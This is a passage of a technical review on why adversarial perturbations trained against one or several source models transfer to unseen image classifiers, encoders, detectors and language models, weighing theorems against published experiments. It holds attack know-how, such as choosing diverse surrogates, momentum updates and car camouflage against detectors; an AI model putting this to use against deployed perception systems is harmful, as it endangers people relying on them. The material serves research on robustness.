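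The transferability error in the linear example follows the same rate when the number of models, N, is large, and is close to 4.5/N. For 64 models this approximation gives 0.07, near the true error of 0.06. For one model it gives 4.5, although the true error is 0.68 and the error cannot exceed 2. Liu and colleagues prove their result for the limit of many models, so it gives no reliable figure for a single source.

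The theorem's constants may not be informative even with 64 source models. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, Liu and colleagues derive an average gap of D/(2N), where D is the number of input values and N is the number of source models. Their images have 224 by 224 pixels and three colour channels, so D is 150,528. With 64 models, the formula gives a gap of about 1,200, but they report that the loss usually lies between 0 and 10. The gap would fall to 10 at roughly 7,500 models. The formula also requires the gradients' covariance to equal the curvature, an identity that statisticians use when fitting the parameters of a correct model. They give no argument that this identity also holds for pixels.

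The perturbation budget causes another difficulty, because the best perturbation often lies on the edge of the allowed region, where the loss is still rising and the gradient is not zero. This happens in the linear example, where the population gradient equals s everywhere. The 1/N rate still holds there because the limit on length has a smooth, curved edge. If the budget instead caps the change to each pixel, as Liu and colleagues' budget does, the error shrinks much faster than 1/N once most pixels have the right sign.

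Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not describe their experiments. They took source and target models from public libraries, and most were trained on ImageNet, so the models were not independent draws. They call the theorem only "a sign of convergence", and the success rates they measured grow with the logarithm of the number of models. With few source models, the success rate also varied widely depending on which ones they picked, so any result from a single source model partly reflects that particular model.

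### When source and target come from different families

Independence can fail in two ways. One is that the source models resemble one another. Yao and colleagues note that classifiers trained on similar data tend to get the same easy images right and the same hard images wrong. Their general bound includes a penalty for this dependence. In a simplified case, the bound still shrinks towards zero if the number of models dependent on one another grows more slowly than N, but it does not if that number is a fixed share of the models.

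The other failure is that the unseen model comes from a different distribution than the sources. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, give the example of training against ResNet-50 and testing on ViT. Both may have learned from the same images, but they differ in architecture and training, so ViT is not another draw from the distribution that produced ResNet-50. The authors therefore split the loss on the target models:

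loss on targets = loss on sources + (loss on targets − loss on sources).

Their loss measures the attack's failure, so lower is better. With N source models, they arrive at

loss on targets ≤ loss on the N sources + sharpness + D/c₁ + c₂r + confidence term.

Sharpness is the most that the source loss can rise when the perturbed image moves by up to a distance ρ, so it is low when the loss is flat around that image. An unseen model's loss surface may resemble a slightly shifted copy of the source's, and a perturbation in a flat region should still work after the shift. D is the discrepancy between source and target models. In its simplest form, it is the largest difference in average loss between the two groups, over all perturbations that bring the source loss down to r or less. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the measure of distance between distributions, and in the simplest form we can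 set c₁ to 1 and drop c₂r.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) gives a bound with a similar structure, treating the source model as a training domain and the target as an unknown test domain. The bound combines a measure of flatness with the largest difference between the two models' losses near the perturbed image.

Zheng and colleagues' confidence term has N − 1 in its denominator, so the bound is undefined for a single source model. The term also grows with the number of pixels. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with ρ equal to the perturbation budget and losses between 0 and 1, the term stays above 1 until there are more than 26,000 source models. A larger ρ lowers the number of models needed but raises the sharpness.

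In its simplest form, the discrepancy is defined as the worst possible failure to transfer, so it comes close to restating the problem. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker cannot compute it for an unknown target, but one can gauge its size after testing both models. In the benchmark, the iterated update fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images and ViT on 7.5%. If each unfooled image counts as a loss of 1, the discrepancy between these two models is at least about 0.92, close to the largest possible value.

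Still, the split separates two causes of poor transfer that the common claim treats as one. More sources of the same kind reduce sampling error but not the discrepancy. The linear example shows this if the private part of each gradient now includes a component of length 2 shared by the model's family. The remaining component, specific to the individual model, has length √5, so the private part still has length 3.

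| Source models | Effect on an unseen model of a family used in training | Effect on an unseen model of another family |
|---|---|---|
| One from family A | 1.58 | 0.32 |
| Two from family A | 1.83 | 0.37 |
| 64 from family A | 2.22 | 0.44 |
| One from A and one from B | 1.28 | 0.43 |

With sources from family A alone, the effect on other families cannot exceed 0.45, however many models are added. One source from each of two families has almost as much effect on other families as 64 sources from a single family. It also raises the effect on family B from 0.32 to 1.28, but reduces the effect on family A.

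*RAPID* found that protection trained against one encoder transferred poorly to distant families, but training against several broadened it substantially. The paper notes that many image generators rely on a small set of encoder families. A few well-chosen source encoders can therefore cover much of what is in use. Coverage is harder among image classifiers. Wang and colleagues found that attacks using several source models did consistently well on convolutional networks but gave more variable results on transformers.

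### Does the theory support choosing diverse sources?

The family example favours variety, and Yao and colleagues recommend it too, but partly on the basis of a weaker argument. For squared loss, they use an exact identity:

Lₚ(δ) = (average prediction − y)² + variance of the predictions.

They call the squared difference "vulnerability" and the variance "diversity". The transferability error is a constant minus both, so a perturbation transfers better when either rises. They therefore conclude that an attacker should choose source models that are strong and diverse.

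The conclusion does not follow from the identity. The average and the variance are taken over all models in the collection, whichever ones are used as sources. The choice of sources therefore affects them only by changing the perturbation that training finds, and the identity cannot be used to tell which sources lead to a good perturbation. A version of the identity also holds for the source models alone, but it describes the empirical loss, which can be high even when the perturbation does not transfer.

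A perturbation that increases the variance of the models' predictions can fool fewer models. If the correct label is +1 and a negative prediction counts as a mistake, a perturbation that makes every model predict −0.5 fools them all, with a squared loss of 2.25. Another perturbation makes half of the models predict −2 and leaves the other half at +1. The average prediction is the same, but the variance adds 2.25 and doubles the average loss to 4.5. Judged by the loss, the second perturbation transfers better, but it fools only half of the models.

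Diversity also plays a small role in the measurements. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of three image datasets, used up to 18 at once as sources, and tested the perturbations on a separately trained ResNet-18. As the attack took more steps, the variance stayed at about a tenth of the loss. On CIFAR-10, adding source models increased the success rate even where the variance fell.

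They also cite the dependence penalty in their general bound as support, since the bound is tighter when the sources are less dependent. But independent models can still be very similar. Two models drawn independently from a family of near-identical networks incur no dependence penalty, yet a perturbation trained on both may still fail on every model outside that family.

Zheng and colleagues have a better argument, based on coverage. Because the target is unknown, they mix source models that should be fooled in different ways, so that at least some resemble it. They use both convolutional and transformer-like networks, with ordinary and adversarially trained versions of each. The discrepancy term motivates this choice but doesn't prove it right, because nobody can calculate the term for an unknown target.

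Direct tests also favour varied source models. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), a set of four models from different families generally transferred better than sets of four from one convolutional family, such as four ResNets or four VGGs. Gains slowed once more than about 20 models were available. Other methods reduce the differences between the source models' gradients during training, because conflicting gradients can stall the optimiser. An attacker can combine the two approaches by choosing varied models for coverage and favouring the directions on which their gradients agree.

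## What models share and what is peculiar to each

The linear example assumed that every model's gradient has a shared part and a private part. The second premise of the common claim depends on this assumption, because it requires that some of the weaknesses a perturbation exploits belong to one model alone. Experiments on trained networks have found both shared and private weaknesses. The balance between them depends on the perturbation budget and on how closely the models are related.

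### Fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the weaknesses that models share to the training data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, where x is an image and y is its correct label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after the worst allowed change to each image. They call useful features that fail this test "non-robust". An example would be a texture that often appears in images of cats but is too faint for people to notice. Networks trained for accuracy use such features, and two networks trained on similar data probably learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses these shared features would then fool both networks.

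To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images until a standard network gave a chosen wrong label, then relabelled each image with that label, so a person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the wrong labels at random, and 43.7% when they had given all images of a class the same wrong label. Guessing would get 10% right, so the perturbations must contain information about the classes that a new network can use.

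Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that with random labels, the perturbations also contain faint traces of robust features, which account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. These traces cannot easily explain the result with fixed labels, where the robust features point to the wrong answer. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unmodified images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the original test set. He regards the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from a model's errors. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions the division between robust and fragile features, arguing that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones.

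In a further test, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-label images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often ResNet-50's perturbations fooled ordinary networks of that architecture. This is what one would expect if transfer depends on networks learning the same fragile features, though five architectures is a small sample.

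### Nearby boundaries and many directions

A model's decision boundary is the surface where its answer changes. If two models have boundaries close together, a perturbation that goes a little past the first will also cross the second. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the gap between boundaries for several kinds of classifier on handwritten digits. For most pairs, this gap was smaller than the distance from the image to either boundary. In one comparison, the source model's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and the gap to an adversarially trained network's boundary was 0.63. The perturbations had length 5, more than enough to cross both.

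Models can be fooled without using any model's gradient. One experiment shifted each test digit along the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network and from almost 100% to 76% for a convolutional one. This perturbation depends only on the data, so the weakness it exploits cannot be specific to any one of the models.

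Tramèr and colleagues then looked for perpendicular perturbations that each fooled the source model. With two fully connected networks, they found 44 such directions per image on average, of which 25 also fooled the second network. With two convolutional networks, they found 15, of which only two transferred. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) also measured boundary distances along many perpendicular directions. The distance grew mostly over the first few directions, so a model has many routes of nearly equal length across its boundary.

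### Perturbations that fool only one model

Nakkiran (*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, 2019) built perturbations meant to fool one model but not others. He trained a ResNet-18 as the source and ten more ResNet-18s on the same data, starting from different random weights. Each update to a perturbation pushed the source towards a chosen wrong label while keeping the other ten on the correct one. He then tested the perturbations, with a budget of 8/255, on a newly trained ResNet-18.

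| Perturbation | Chosen label on the source | Chosen label on a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Built to be private | 98.6% | 0.8% |

Even networks that differ only in the randomness of their training therefore have private weaknesses. Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment with private perturbations, and the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for ordinary perturbations. The source model had misclassified the privately perturbed images too, so a network can learn from another model's errors only if they contain something it can use.

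Nakkiran had to search for weaknesses that only one model has, so his result does not show how much ordinary perturbations rely on them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated this with a ResNet-50 and four copies trained from different random starting weights. They measured how far each successful perturbation shifted the copies' average output, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A shift near zero suggests that the perturbation exploits a weakness found only in the original ResNet-50.

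| Budget | Source accuracy under attack | Successful perturbations that shifted the copies by less than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Private weaknesses seem to need smaller changes than shared ones, which the optimiser can reach with a larger budget. A shift of 0.1 is a low threshold, so the last row does not by itself show that the premise is almost irrelevant at the usual budget of 16/255. In Nakkiran's experiment, ordinary perturbations with a budget of 8/255 produced the chosen label on a new network only about half the time. One perturbation can exploit both kinds of weakness, disturbing the copies without fooling them as thoroughly as the source. The copies also had the source's architecture and training data, so the measure misses any weakness peculiar to those.

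### Where private weaknesses come from

Some of what is peculiar to a model comes from its random starting weights, and some from a jagged loss, which rises and falls sharply over small changes to the image. Crawford and colleagues found private perturbations, which work only on the source model, in narrow dips of the loss for the chosen label. They found shared ones, which also work on other models, in broader dips. When they slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured the images, the source model gave the correct label again for 86% of the private perturbations. Ordinary perturbations still produced the chosen label 95% of the time.

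A model can also develop weaknesses of its own by fitting chance features of its training data. Nakkiran mislabelled a tenth of a set of almost all-black and all-white images, with pixel values near −1 and +1. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, but a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted even the wrong labels changed its prediction after a perturbation of 0.01. The ResNet had been robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting the mislabelled images. A network trained on a different sample would fit different mislabelled images and presumably have different weaknesses.

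Architecture determines which patterns a model can learn. Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s so that the two values had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear model cannot use this pattern, because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values. Both models were still easy to fool with perturbations made for them, but those perturbations did not transfer to the other model. Without the pattern, more than 60% of perturbations had transferred between the two models.

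The training objective matters as well. In the boundary measurements, the gaps were much larger when the source was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible margin. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this was because they had trained it, unlike the other models, to separate each digit from all the others. Djilani and colleagues' results for ordinary and adversarially trained sources also suggest that the objective matters.

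### Gradient similarity and smoothness

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, relate transfer to the angle θ between the source's gradient and the target's. If the budget limits the perturbation's overall length to ε, and the loss is roughly linear, the target's loss rises by

Δℓ = ε · cos θ · ‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient. An attack on the target itself would raise its loss by ε · ‖g‖. The cosine, known as gradient similarity, is therefore the fraction of that effect that transfers. In the earlier linear example with one source, it was 0.1.

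The cosine depends on both models, but ‖g‖ depends only on the target. When ‖g‖ is small, the target resists perturbations from any source.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten digits and Android malware, using several types of classifier. They trained a more complex and a less complex version of most types, and trained sources and targets on separate data. When the source and target had more similar gradients, the transferred attack kept more of the direct attack's effect. Attacks from less complex sources generally transferred better, even when those sources were trained on a fifth of the data. They attribute this to the loss of less complex sources changing less from one training sample to another. The classifiers were small by current standards, but *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) extended the comparison to deeper networks, with a ResNet-18 as the source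 and a VGG-16 as the target. Changes to the source's training affected gradient similarity and transfer success in much the same way.

A gradient describes the loss only near one image, and smoothness determines how far that description remains accurate. In *TRS* (2021), Yang and colleagues call a model β-smooth if its gradients at any two inputs differ by at most β times the distance between the inputs. A linear loss has β = 0. They prove a lower limit on transfer that rises with gradient similarity, and an upper limit for targeted attacks:

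chance of transfer ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on ordinary images, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either model gives the chosen label before the attack. B is the greatest gradient length, and S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input. The limit applies only when the denominator is positive.

Yang and colleagues conclude that transfer is guaranteed to be low between smooth models whose gradients are at right angles. With the made-up values ξ₁ = ξ₂ = 0.1, ℓ = 5, ε = 0.5, B = 3 and β = 1, the limit on transfer is 11% if the gradients point the same way (S = 1) and 9% if they are at right angles (S = 0). The guarantee therefore comes mostly from the models being smooth and having small gradients, which makes them hard to fool even directly.

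Their experiments also show that dissimilar gradients are not enough. They trained groups of networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on gradient similarity, then attacked each group as a whole with a budget of 0.01. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, compared with 50.5% under the same attack when they also penalised a lack of smoothness. Some of this gain probably comes from each network being harder to fool on its own, so it does not measure how different the networks' weaknesses had become.

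### Transfer between gradients at almost right angles

*Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* compared the signs of four ImageNet networks' gradients on one image. The paper calls their cosine similarity "extremely low" and attributes this to differences in architecture. But three of the four networks belong to the Inception family, so related designs do not ensure similar gradients. The comparison also included no two networks with the same architecture, so it cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of random starting weights.

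The paper's text gives no figure, but a hypothetical cosine of 0.05 shows how transfer can still occur. For vectors of signs, the cosine is 2p − 1, where p is the share of values on which the two agree, so a cosine of 0.05 means they agree on 52.5% of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Two random sets of signs that long would typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero, so 0.05 is almost 20 times the typical chance value.

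Such a small overlap can be enough because deep networks are easy to fool directly. Suppose a direct attack could raise the target's loss by 40, while a rise of 2 would change its prediction. A cosine of 0.05 is then sufficient by the formula of Demontis and colleagues, since 0.05 × 40 = 2.

The same reasoning explains how Tramèr and colleagues could find dozens of mutually perpendicular directions that all succeed. If a perturbation needs a cosine of at least α with a model's gradient to fool the model, up to 1/α² perpendicular directions can meet that requirement. With α = 0.05, that is 400. Perturbations trained on two different models can therefore be perpendicular and still both fool the same model.

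*TRS* shows in a drawing how two models' boundaries can run side by side while each zigzags, so that their local gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. A large enough step still crosses both boundaries. A low cosine between the gradients is good evidence that much of each local gradient is specific to one model, but it can understate what the models share over the distance that a perturbation covers.

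### Encoders

Classifiers with the same categories have outputs that mean the same thing, but encoders return vectors, and nothing in their training fixes what each coordinate stands for. Suppose encoder A turns an image into (a, b), and the system using it reads only the first number. Encoder B turns the same image into (b, a), and its system reads only the second, so the two systems always give the same result. Adding (−1, 0) to A's vector lowers the result by 1, but adding it to B's vector changes only the number that B's system ignores.

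Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove a general version of this. Their first network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the internal vector and w contains the weights applied to it. The second has the internal vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Q cancels, so the two networks give the same output for every input, including perturbed ones. But adding the same δ to both internal vectors shifts the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ).

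If Q is a random rotation, the effect on the second network is as likely to help the attacker as to hinder the attack. The typical size of this effect, relative to that of the best attack on the first network, is 1/√H, where H is the number of entries in the vector. For H = 512, the typical relative size is about 0.04, and the chance that the relative effect exceeds 0.2 in either direction is below one in 10,000.

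Gupta and colleagues tested transfer between ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seeds. Perturbations of the input images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on unseen networks as on the source networks. Perturbations of internal vectors transferred much less, and adding source networks did not help. Perturbations at the first layer transferred occasionally, perhaps because the networks' internal vectors had diverged less there.

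In language models, changes to internal vectors transferred consistently between 13 versions of one model but rarely between independently developed models. The average cosine between internal vectors was above 0.9 for the versions and below 0.05 for the independent models. However, some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99 on a similarity measure that ignores rotation, so they may hold much of the same information, arranged differently.

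The theorem is less discouraging for perturbations of images and sounds, because these change the input even when the loss is defined on an encoder's vectors. If B's vectors are a rotated copy of A's, a pixel change that moves A's vector by 3 also moves B's by 3. Stretching matters more, because if A returns (a, b) and B returns (a/10, 10b), a pixel change that raises a by 3 moves B's vector by only 0.3. A system that multiplies B's first number by ten would still be fully affected, so the distance an encoder's vector moves doesn't reliably predict the damage. Real encoders can also differ in what they keep. If A responds to a detail that B discards, perturbing that detail does nothing to B, however the vectors are arranged.

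Gupta and colleagues extend their argument to models that take both images and text as input. Many of these models use a separately trained adapter to turn an encoder's output into vectors for the language model, and these vectors differed greatly between the models they compared. They therefore treat changing an image as more like changing something inside the model than changing its input. This is an analogy, since pixels are still inputs and the theorem guarantees that any pixel change transfers between models that compute the same function.

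### What would refute the premise

Two networks can have different weights and still share every weakness to changes in the input, as the pair in the theorem does. Reordering a network's hidden units along with their connections produces such a pair. The premise that models have weaknesses of their own can therefore hold only for models that compute different functions.

Repeating Nakkiran's search can test whether a model has weaknesses that a separately trained model lacks. The search is for a perturbation within the budget that fools model A but leaves model B correct. If none exists, A has no weakness of its own relative to B. Nakkiran found such perturbations for the ResNet-18s he trained, so those models do have weaknesses they don't share.

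Another part of the premise is that ordinary training exploits features peculiar to the model it is run against. If it exploited only what models share, perturbations trained on model A would work as well on model B as those trained on B itself. The same would have to hold in the other direction, since B might simply be easier to fool. By this test, the premise held for all nine object detectors that Lin and colleagues compared, since each was most vulnerable to the patch trained on it.

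## Whether training against one model is unstable

The fourth premise of the common claim is that dependence on one model makes training unstable. "Unstable" can mean at least four things here:

- The updates swing from step to step, and the perturbation settles in a poor local optimum.
- The outcome depends heavily on which source model the attacker picks.
- A network that generates perturbations collapses onto one trick.
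- The attacked model is itself learning, so the perturbation has to follow a moving target.

Training can suffer from any one of these without the others, and some of them can occur with any number of source models.

### Updates that swing

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, measured swinging on a single frozen classifier, Inception-v3. They ran the iterated update and calculated the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, averaged over 1,000 images. They then repeated the run with momentum:

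G₍ₜ₊₁₎ = μ · G₍ₜ₎ + g₍ₜ₎ / ‖g₍ₜ₎‖₁, followed by a step of α · sign(G₍ₜ₊₁₎).

Here g is the current gradient, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and G is the running total. With μ = 1, as in most of the experiments, every past gradient counts equally. The cosine was higher with momentum, so the plain update changes direction more.

The swings did no visible harm on the source model, Inception-v3, which the perturbations fooled on 100% of images with or without momentum. On three unseen networks, success averaged 20% without momentum and 44% with it. Dong and colleagues attribute this difference to small pockets around an image in which only the source model errs. They call these pockets "poor local maxima", though they are poor only for transfer. Settling in such a pocket is overfitting, so it is not separate evidence for the fourth premise. Dong and colleagues also mention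 that momentum may improve transfer because steadier updates make the perturbation larger overall.

Some of the swinging comes from the update rule. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out that an update based only on gradient signs may never converge, even on a loss with a single peak. A made-up loss on two pixels shows how:

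L = −|δ₁ − δ₂ − 0.03| − 0.5 · |δ₁ + δ₂ − 0.08|.

The loss peaks at δ = (0.055, 0.025). At (0, 0) the gradient is (1.5, −0.5), so the sign update raises the first pixel and lowers the second. Two steps of 0.01 lead to (0.02, −0.02), where the gradient is (−0.5, 1.5) and the update reverses. The perturbation then swings between (0.02, −0.02) and (0.01, −0.01). The two gradients add up to (1, 1), which favors brightening both pixels, but taking only their signs discards this information. Momentum keeps it, which lets the perturbation reach (0.06, 0.02), close to the peak, on the sixth step. The example uses one model, but adding a second with a similar loss would not stop the swings.

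Taking the sign of a gradient is the same as dividing each pixel's gradient by its own current size. Tao and colleagues instead divide by a running average of recent sizes and shrink the steps over time. They prove that their version with momentum converges if the loss has a single peak within the budget, which may not be true of real networks. With ResNet-34 as the only source and a budget of 8/255, momentum alone raised average success on seven unseen models from 13.9% to 27.0%, and their change raised it further to 28.9%. Failure to converge therefore seems to explain little of the poor transfer.

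An attacker can also steady the updates without a second model. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021) corrected each gradient using gradients from 20 random points near the previous image. With Inception-v3 as the source, this raised the success rate on a ResNet-101 from 35.7% to 60.2%, while the rate on the source stayed at 100%. The method needs about 20 times as many gradients, and averaging over nearby points also smooths bumps in the loss, so steadier directions may account for only part of the gain.

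Nobody seems to have compared the swings when training against one model with those when training against several. The results of Dong and colleagues allow an indirect test, because if extra source models steadied the updates, momentum should help less when they are used. They trained against either one or three of four networks and tested on the others.

| Source models | Plain iterated update | With momentum | Share of failures removed |
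|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24% | 52% | 37% |
| Three | 58% | 79% | 50% |

Momentum removed a larger share of the failures with three sources than with one. The extra sources greatly improved transfer, but there is no sign that they made momentum less necessary.

Training a perturbation for a physical object can also be unstable because the viewpoint changes between images. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a camouflage pattern for the whole surface of a car in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*. Each training image shows the car from one side, so the detectors' gradients reach only the visible part, but a penalty that keeps the pattern smooth acts on the entire surface and gradually erases what earlier steps built on the hidden side. They solved this by freezing the hidden parts during each update. The problem would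 arise with one detector or with many.

### Results that depend on the chosen source

The evidence is better for the claim that results depend on which single model an attacker picks. For example, Liu and colleagues found wide variation with few source models in their scaling-law study. They drew the models from a pool of 64, so the variation has to shrink for large sets. Two random sets of 32 share half their models on average, and there is only one set of 64. This overlap does not affect the finding for small sets.

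Wang and He's results show roughly how large the effect is. They used each of four networks in turn as the source, and the table shows the success of the weakest and the strongest source on each unseen network.

| Model tested | Momentum | Momentum with variance tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 56.3–60.7% | 75.1–77.9% |
| Inception-v4 | 43.6–51.6% | 68.9–72.1% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 42.4–50.5% | 68.1–71.2% |
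| ResNet-101 | 35.7–46.8% | 60.2–67.7% |

With momentum, the choice of source model changed success by 4 to 11 percentage points. Variance tuning narrowed the gap to between 3 and 8 points, so a better optimiser can reduce the dependence on the source without adding models. The gap did not narrow on three adversarially trained networks. On the most resistant of these, success ranged from 6% to 13% with momentum and from 18% to 34% with variance tuning. Three of the four sources contain Inception designs, so a more varied set would probably have given larger differences.

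Published success rates can differ even when the source model is the same. Dong and colleagues and Wang and He both used the three Inception networks and ran the same momentum update with the same budget and number of steps. For all six pairs of source and unseen model among these networks, Dong and colleagues' success rates were 5 to 11 points higher. Each team had sampled its own 1,000 images, and their code may have differed too. A gap of this size between two source models therefore means little unless the same researchers tested both on the same images.

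This dependence makes the outcome hard to predict but does not make the training itself unstable. Training against several models reduces the risk that comes from choosing a bad one.

### Generators that collapse onto one trick

In image generation, "mode collapse" means that a generator produces only a few kinds of picture. Similarly, a network that generates perturbations could add nearly the same pattern to every image. This is not a failure if the goal is a universal perturbation, which is a single pattern by design. Collapse weakens the attack only if the repeated pattern works on fewer images, or transfers to fewer models, than patterns tailored to each image would.

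There seems to be no direct evidence that training against one frozen model causes this kind of collapse. The generators that Mopuri and colleagues trained against single classifiers had high success rates on those classifiers, but success rates do not measure how varied the perturbations were.

The nearest example is a different failure, described in *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025). The paper's generator takes a picture of a target class and perturbs another image so that a classifier assigns it to that class. When the researchers applied the total loss to the whole generator, the part meant to process the target picture failed to learn. They attribute this to how they applied the loss, so the result doesn't show whether a second source model would have helped.

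A perturbation can also rely too heavily on a small part of the image. In the camouflage study, Liu and colleagues found that training tended to concentrate the attack on a few vulnerable pixels, so covering those pixels defeated it. They discuss this as a problem of joint training, and they used four detectors, so training against several models clearly does not rule it out. To prevent it, they blanked out random blocks of the pattern during training, which forces the remaining blocks to work without them.

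### A target that is also learning

The best-known evidence that several opponents make training more reliable comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones train against each other. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues write in *Multi-objective training of Generative Adversarial Networks with multiple discriminators* that the discriminator often learns to spot the fakes so quickly that it gives the generator no useful gradient. The generator may then diverge or produce too little variety.

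Durugkar, Gemp and Mahadevan (2016), in *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks*, trained one generator against several discriminators. Earlier GANs had needed a modified loss to get through early training, but theirs trained reliably with the original one. Over five runs, training was also faster and varied less. But on handwritten digits, an ordinary GAN with one discriminator beat two of their multi-discriminator versions.

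Albuquerque and colleagues later gave more weight to the discriminators that the generator was failing to fool. They tested the variety of the generator's output on images of stacked handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. Their generator covered 777 combinations with eight discriminators and all 1,000 with 16 or 24, while a standard GAN covered 99. PacDCGAN2, a GAN from another paper, lets the discriminator judge two samples together, and it also covered all 1,000. Collapse can therefore be remedied by adding discriminators or by changing what the discriminator sees.

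None of this carries over automatically to a frozen source model, because a GAN has a problem that a frozen model lacks. Suppose that a generator controls a number x and tries to lower the product xy, while a discriminator controls y and tries to raise it. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, the new values are

x − ηy and y + ηx.

The balance point is (0, 0), but each round multiplies the squared distance from it by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the pair is 1.64 times as far away after 100 rounds. x and y spiral outwards because each update uses the other variable's previous value. If y stays fixed at 1, x instead falls by 0.1 at each step until it reaches its limit.

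A perturbation trained on a frozen model resembles the case with y fixed. If the loss is β-smooth, a plain gradient step of size η raises it by at least

η · (1 − βη/2) · ‖g‖²,

as long as the perturbation stays inside the budget. Any step size below 2/β therefore makes progress until the gradient reaches zero. Sign updates lose this guarantee, as the two-pixel example showed, but the frozen model isn't the reason.

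The weak-gradient problem in GANs applies only partly here. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability close to 1 also produces a very small gradient, but a sign update does not depend on the gradient's size. A frozen model also cannot learn to recognise earlier patterns, so it cannot keep forcing the generator to switch to new ones, as a discriminator can. The comparison with GANs fits better when the attacked model trains at the same time as the perturbation, as in adversarial training.

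### When more models make the gradients cancel

Some evidence suggests adding models makes training harder. Gradient conflict occurs when the source models' gradients for a perturbation point in directions that cancel when averaged. In the scaling-law study, Liu and colleagues ran ten steps of the momentum method on 1 to 30 source models and recorded the size of the averaged gradient. It shrank as they added models and eventually approached zero, which they describe as "complete optimization stagnation". Algorithms designed to reduce the conflict avoided the problem. Liu and colleagues suspect that ordinary models' gradients point in roughly random directions.

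A simple calculation shows how much cancellation to expect. Suppose that each of N gradients has length 1 and that every pair has cosine c. The squared length of their average is then

‖ḡ‖² = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) · c.

For 30 unit-length gradients with an average pairwise cosine of c = 0.1, the squared length of their average is 0.13, so its length is 0.36. If the gradients are unrelated, c is 0 and the length is 0.18, so random directions alone would explain a short average gradient but not one close to zero. For the gradients to cancel completely, c would have to be −1/29, or about −0.03, which means that they would point slightly against one another on average.

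The average gradient can also approach zero because the optimiser is approaching an optimum. At an optimum inside the budget, the source models' gradients cancel out, even if each one is large. Albuquerque and colleagues call a point "Pareto-stationary" if some weighted average of the gradients is zero there. To first order, no small change from such a point improves the result on every model. The size of the average gradient after ten steps doesn't show whether the perturbation has reached such a point or stalled early.

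A shorter gradient also does not shorten the steps. The momentum method divides each gradient by its size and then takes the sign of the running total, so a gradient a thousand times shorter gives exactly the same step, unless it is zero. A shorter gradient does change how much each step achieves. The table gives this effect as a share of what a direct attack on each model would achieve, with a limit on the overall length of the perturbation.

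| Source models | Length of average gradient | Effect on each source | Effect on an unseen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (cosine 0.1 with unseen models) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 30 with cosine 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 30 unrelated | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

When the cosines are equal, the length of the average gradient is also the share of the effect that remains on each source. Normalising restores the length of the step but not the lost effect. Training on 30 related models therefore makes slower progress on each of them, but it nearly triples the effect on an unseen model. This fits another result from Liu and colleagues, that the momentum method's success kept rising as they added source models, although it did worse than the methods that reduce conflict. "Stagnation" is therefore too strong a word to describe the attack as a whole.

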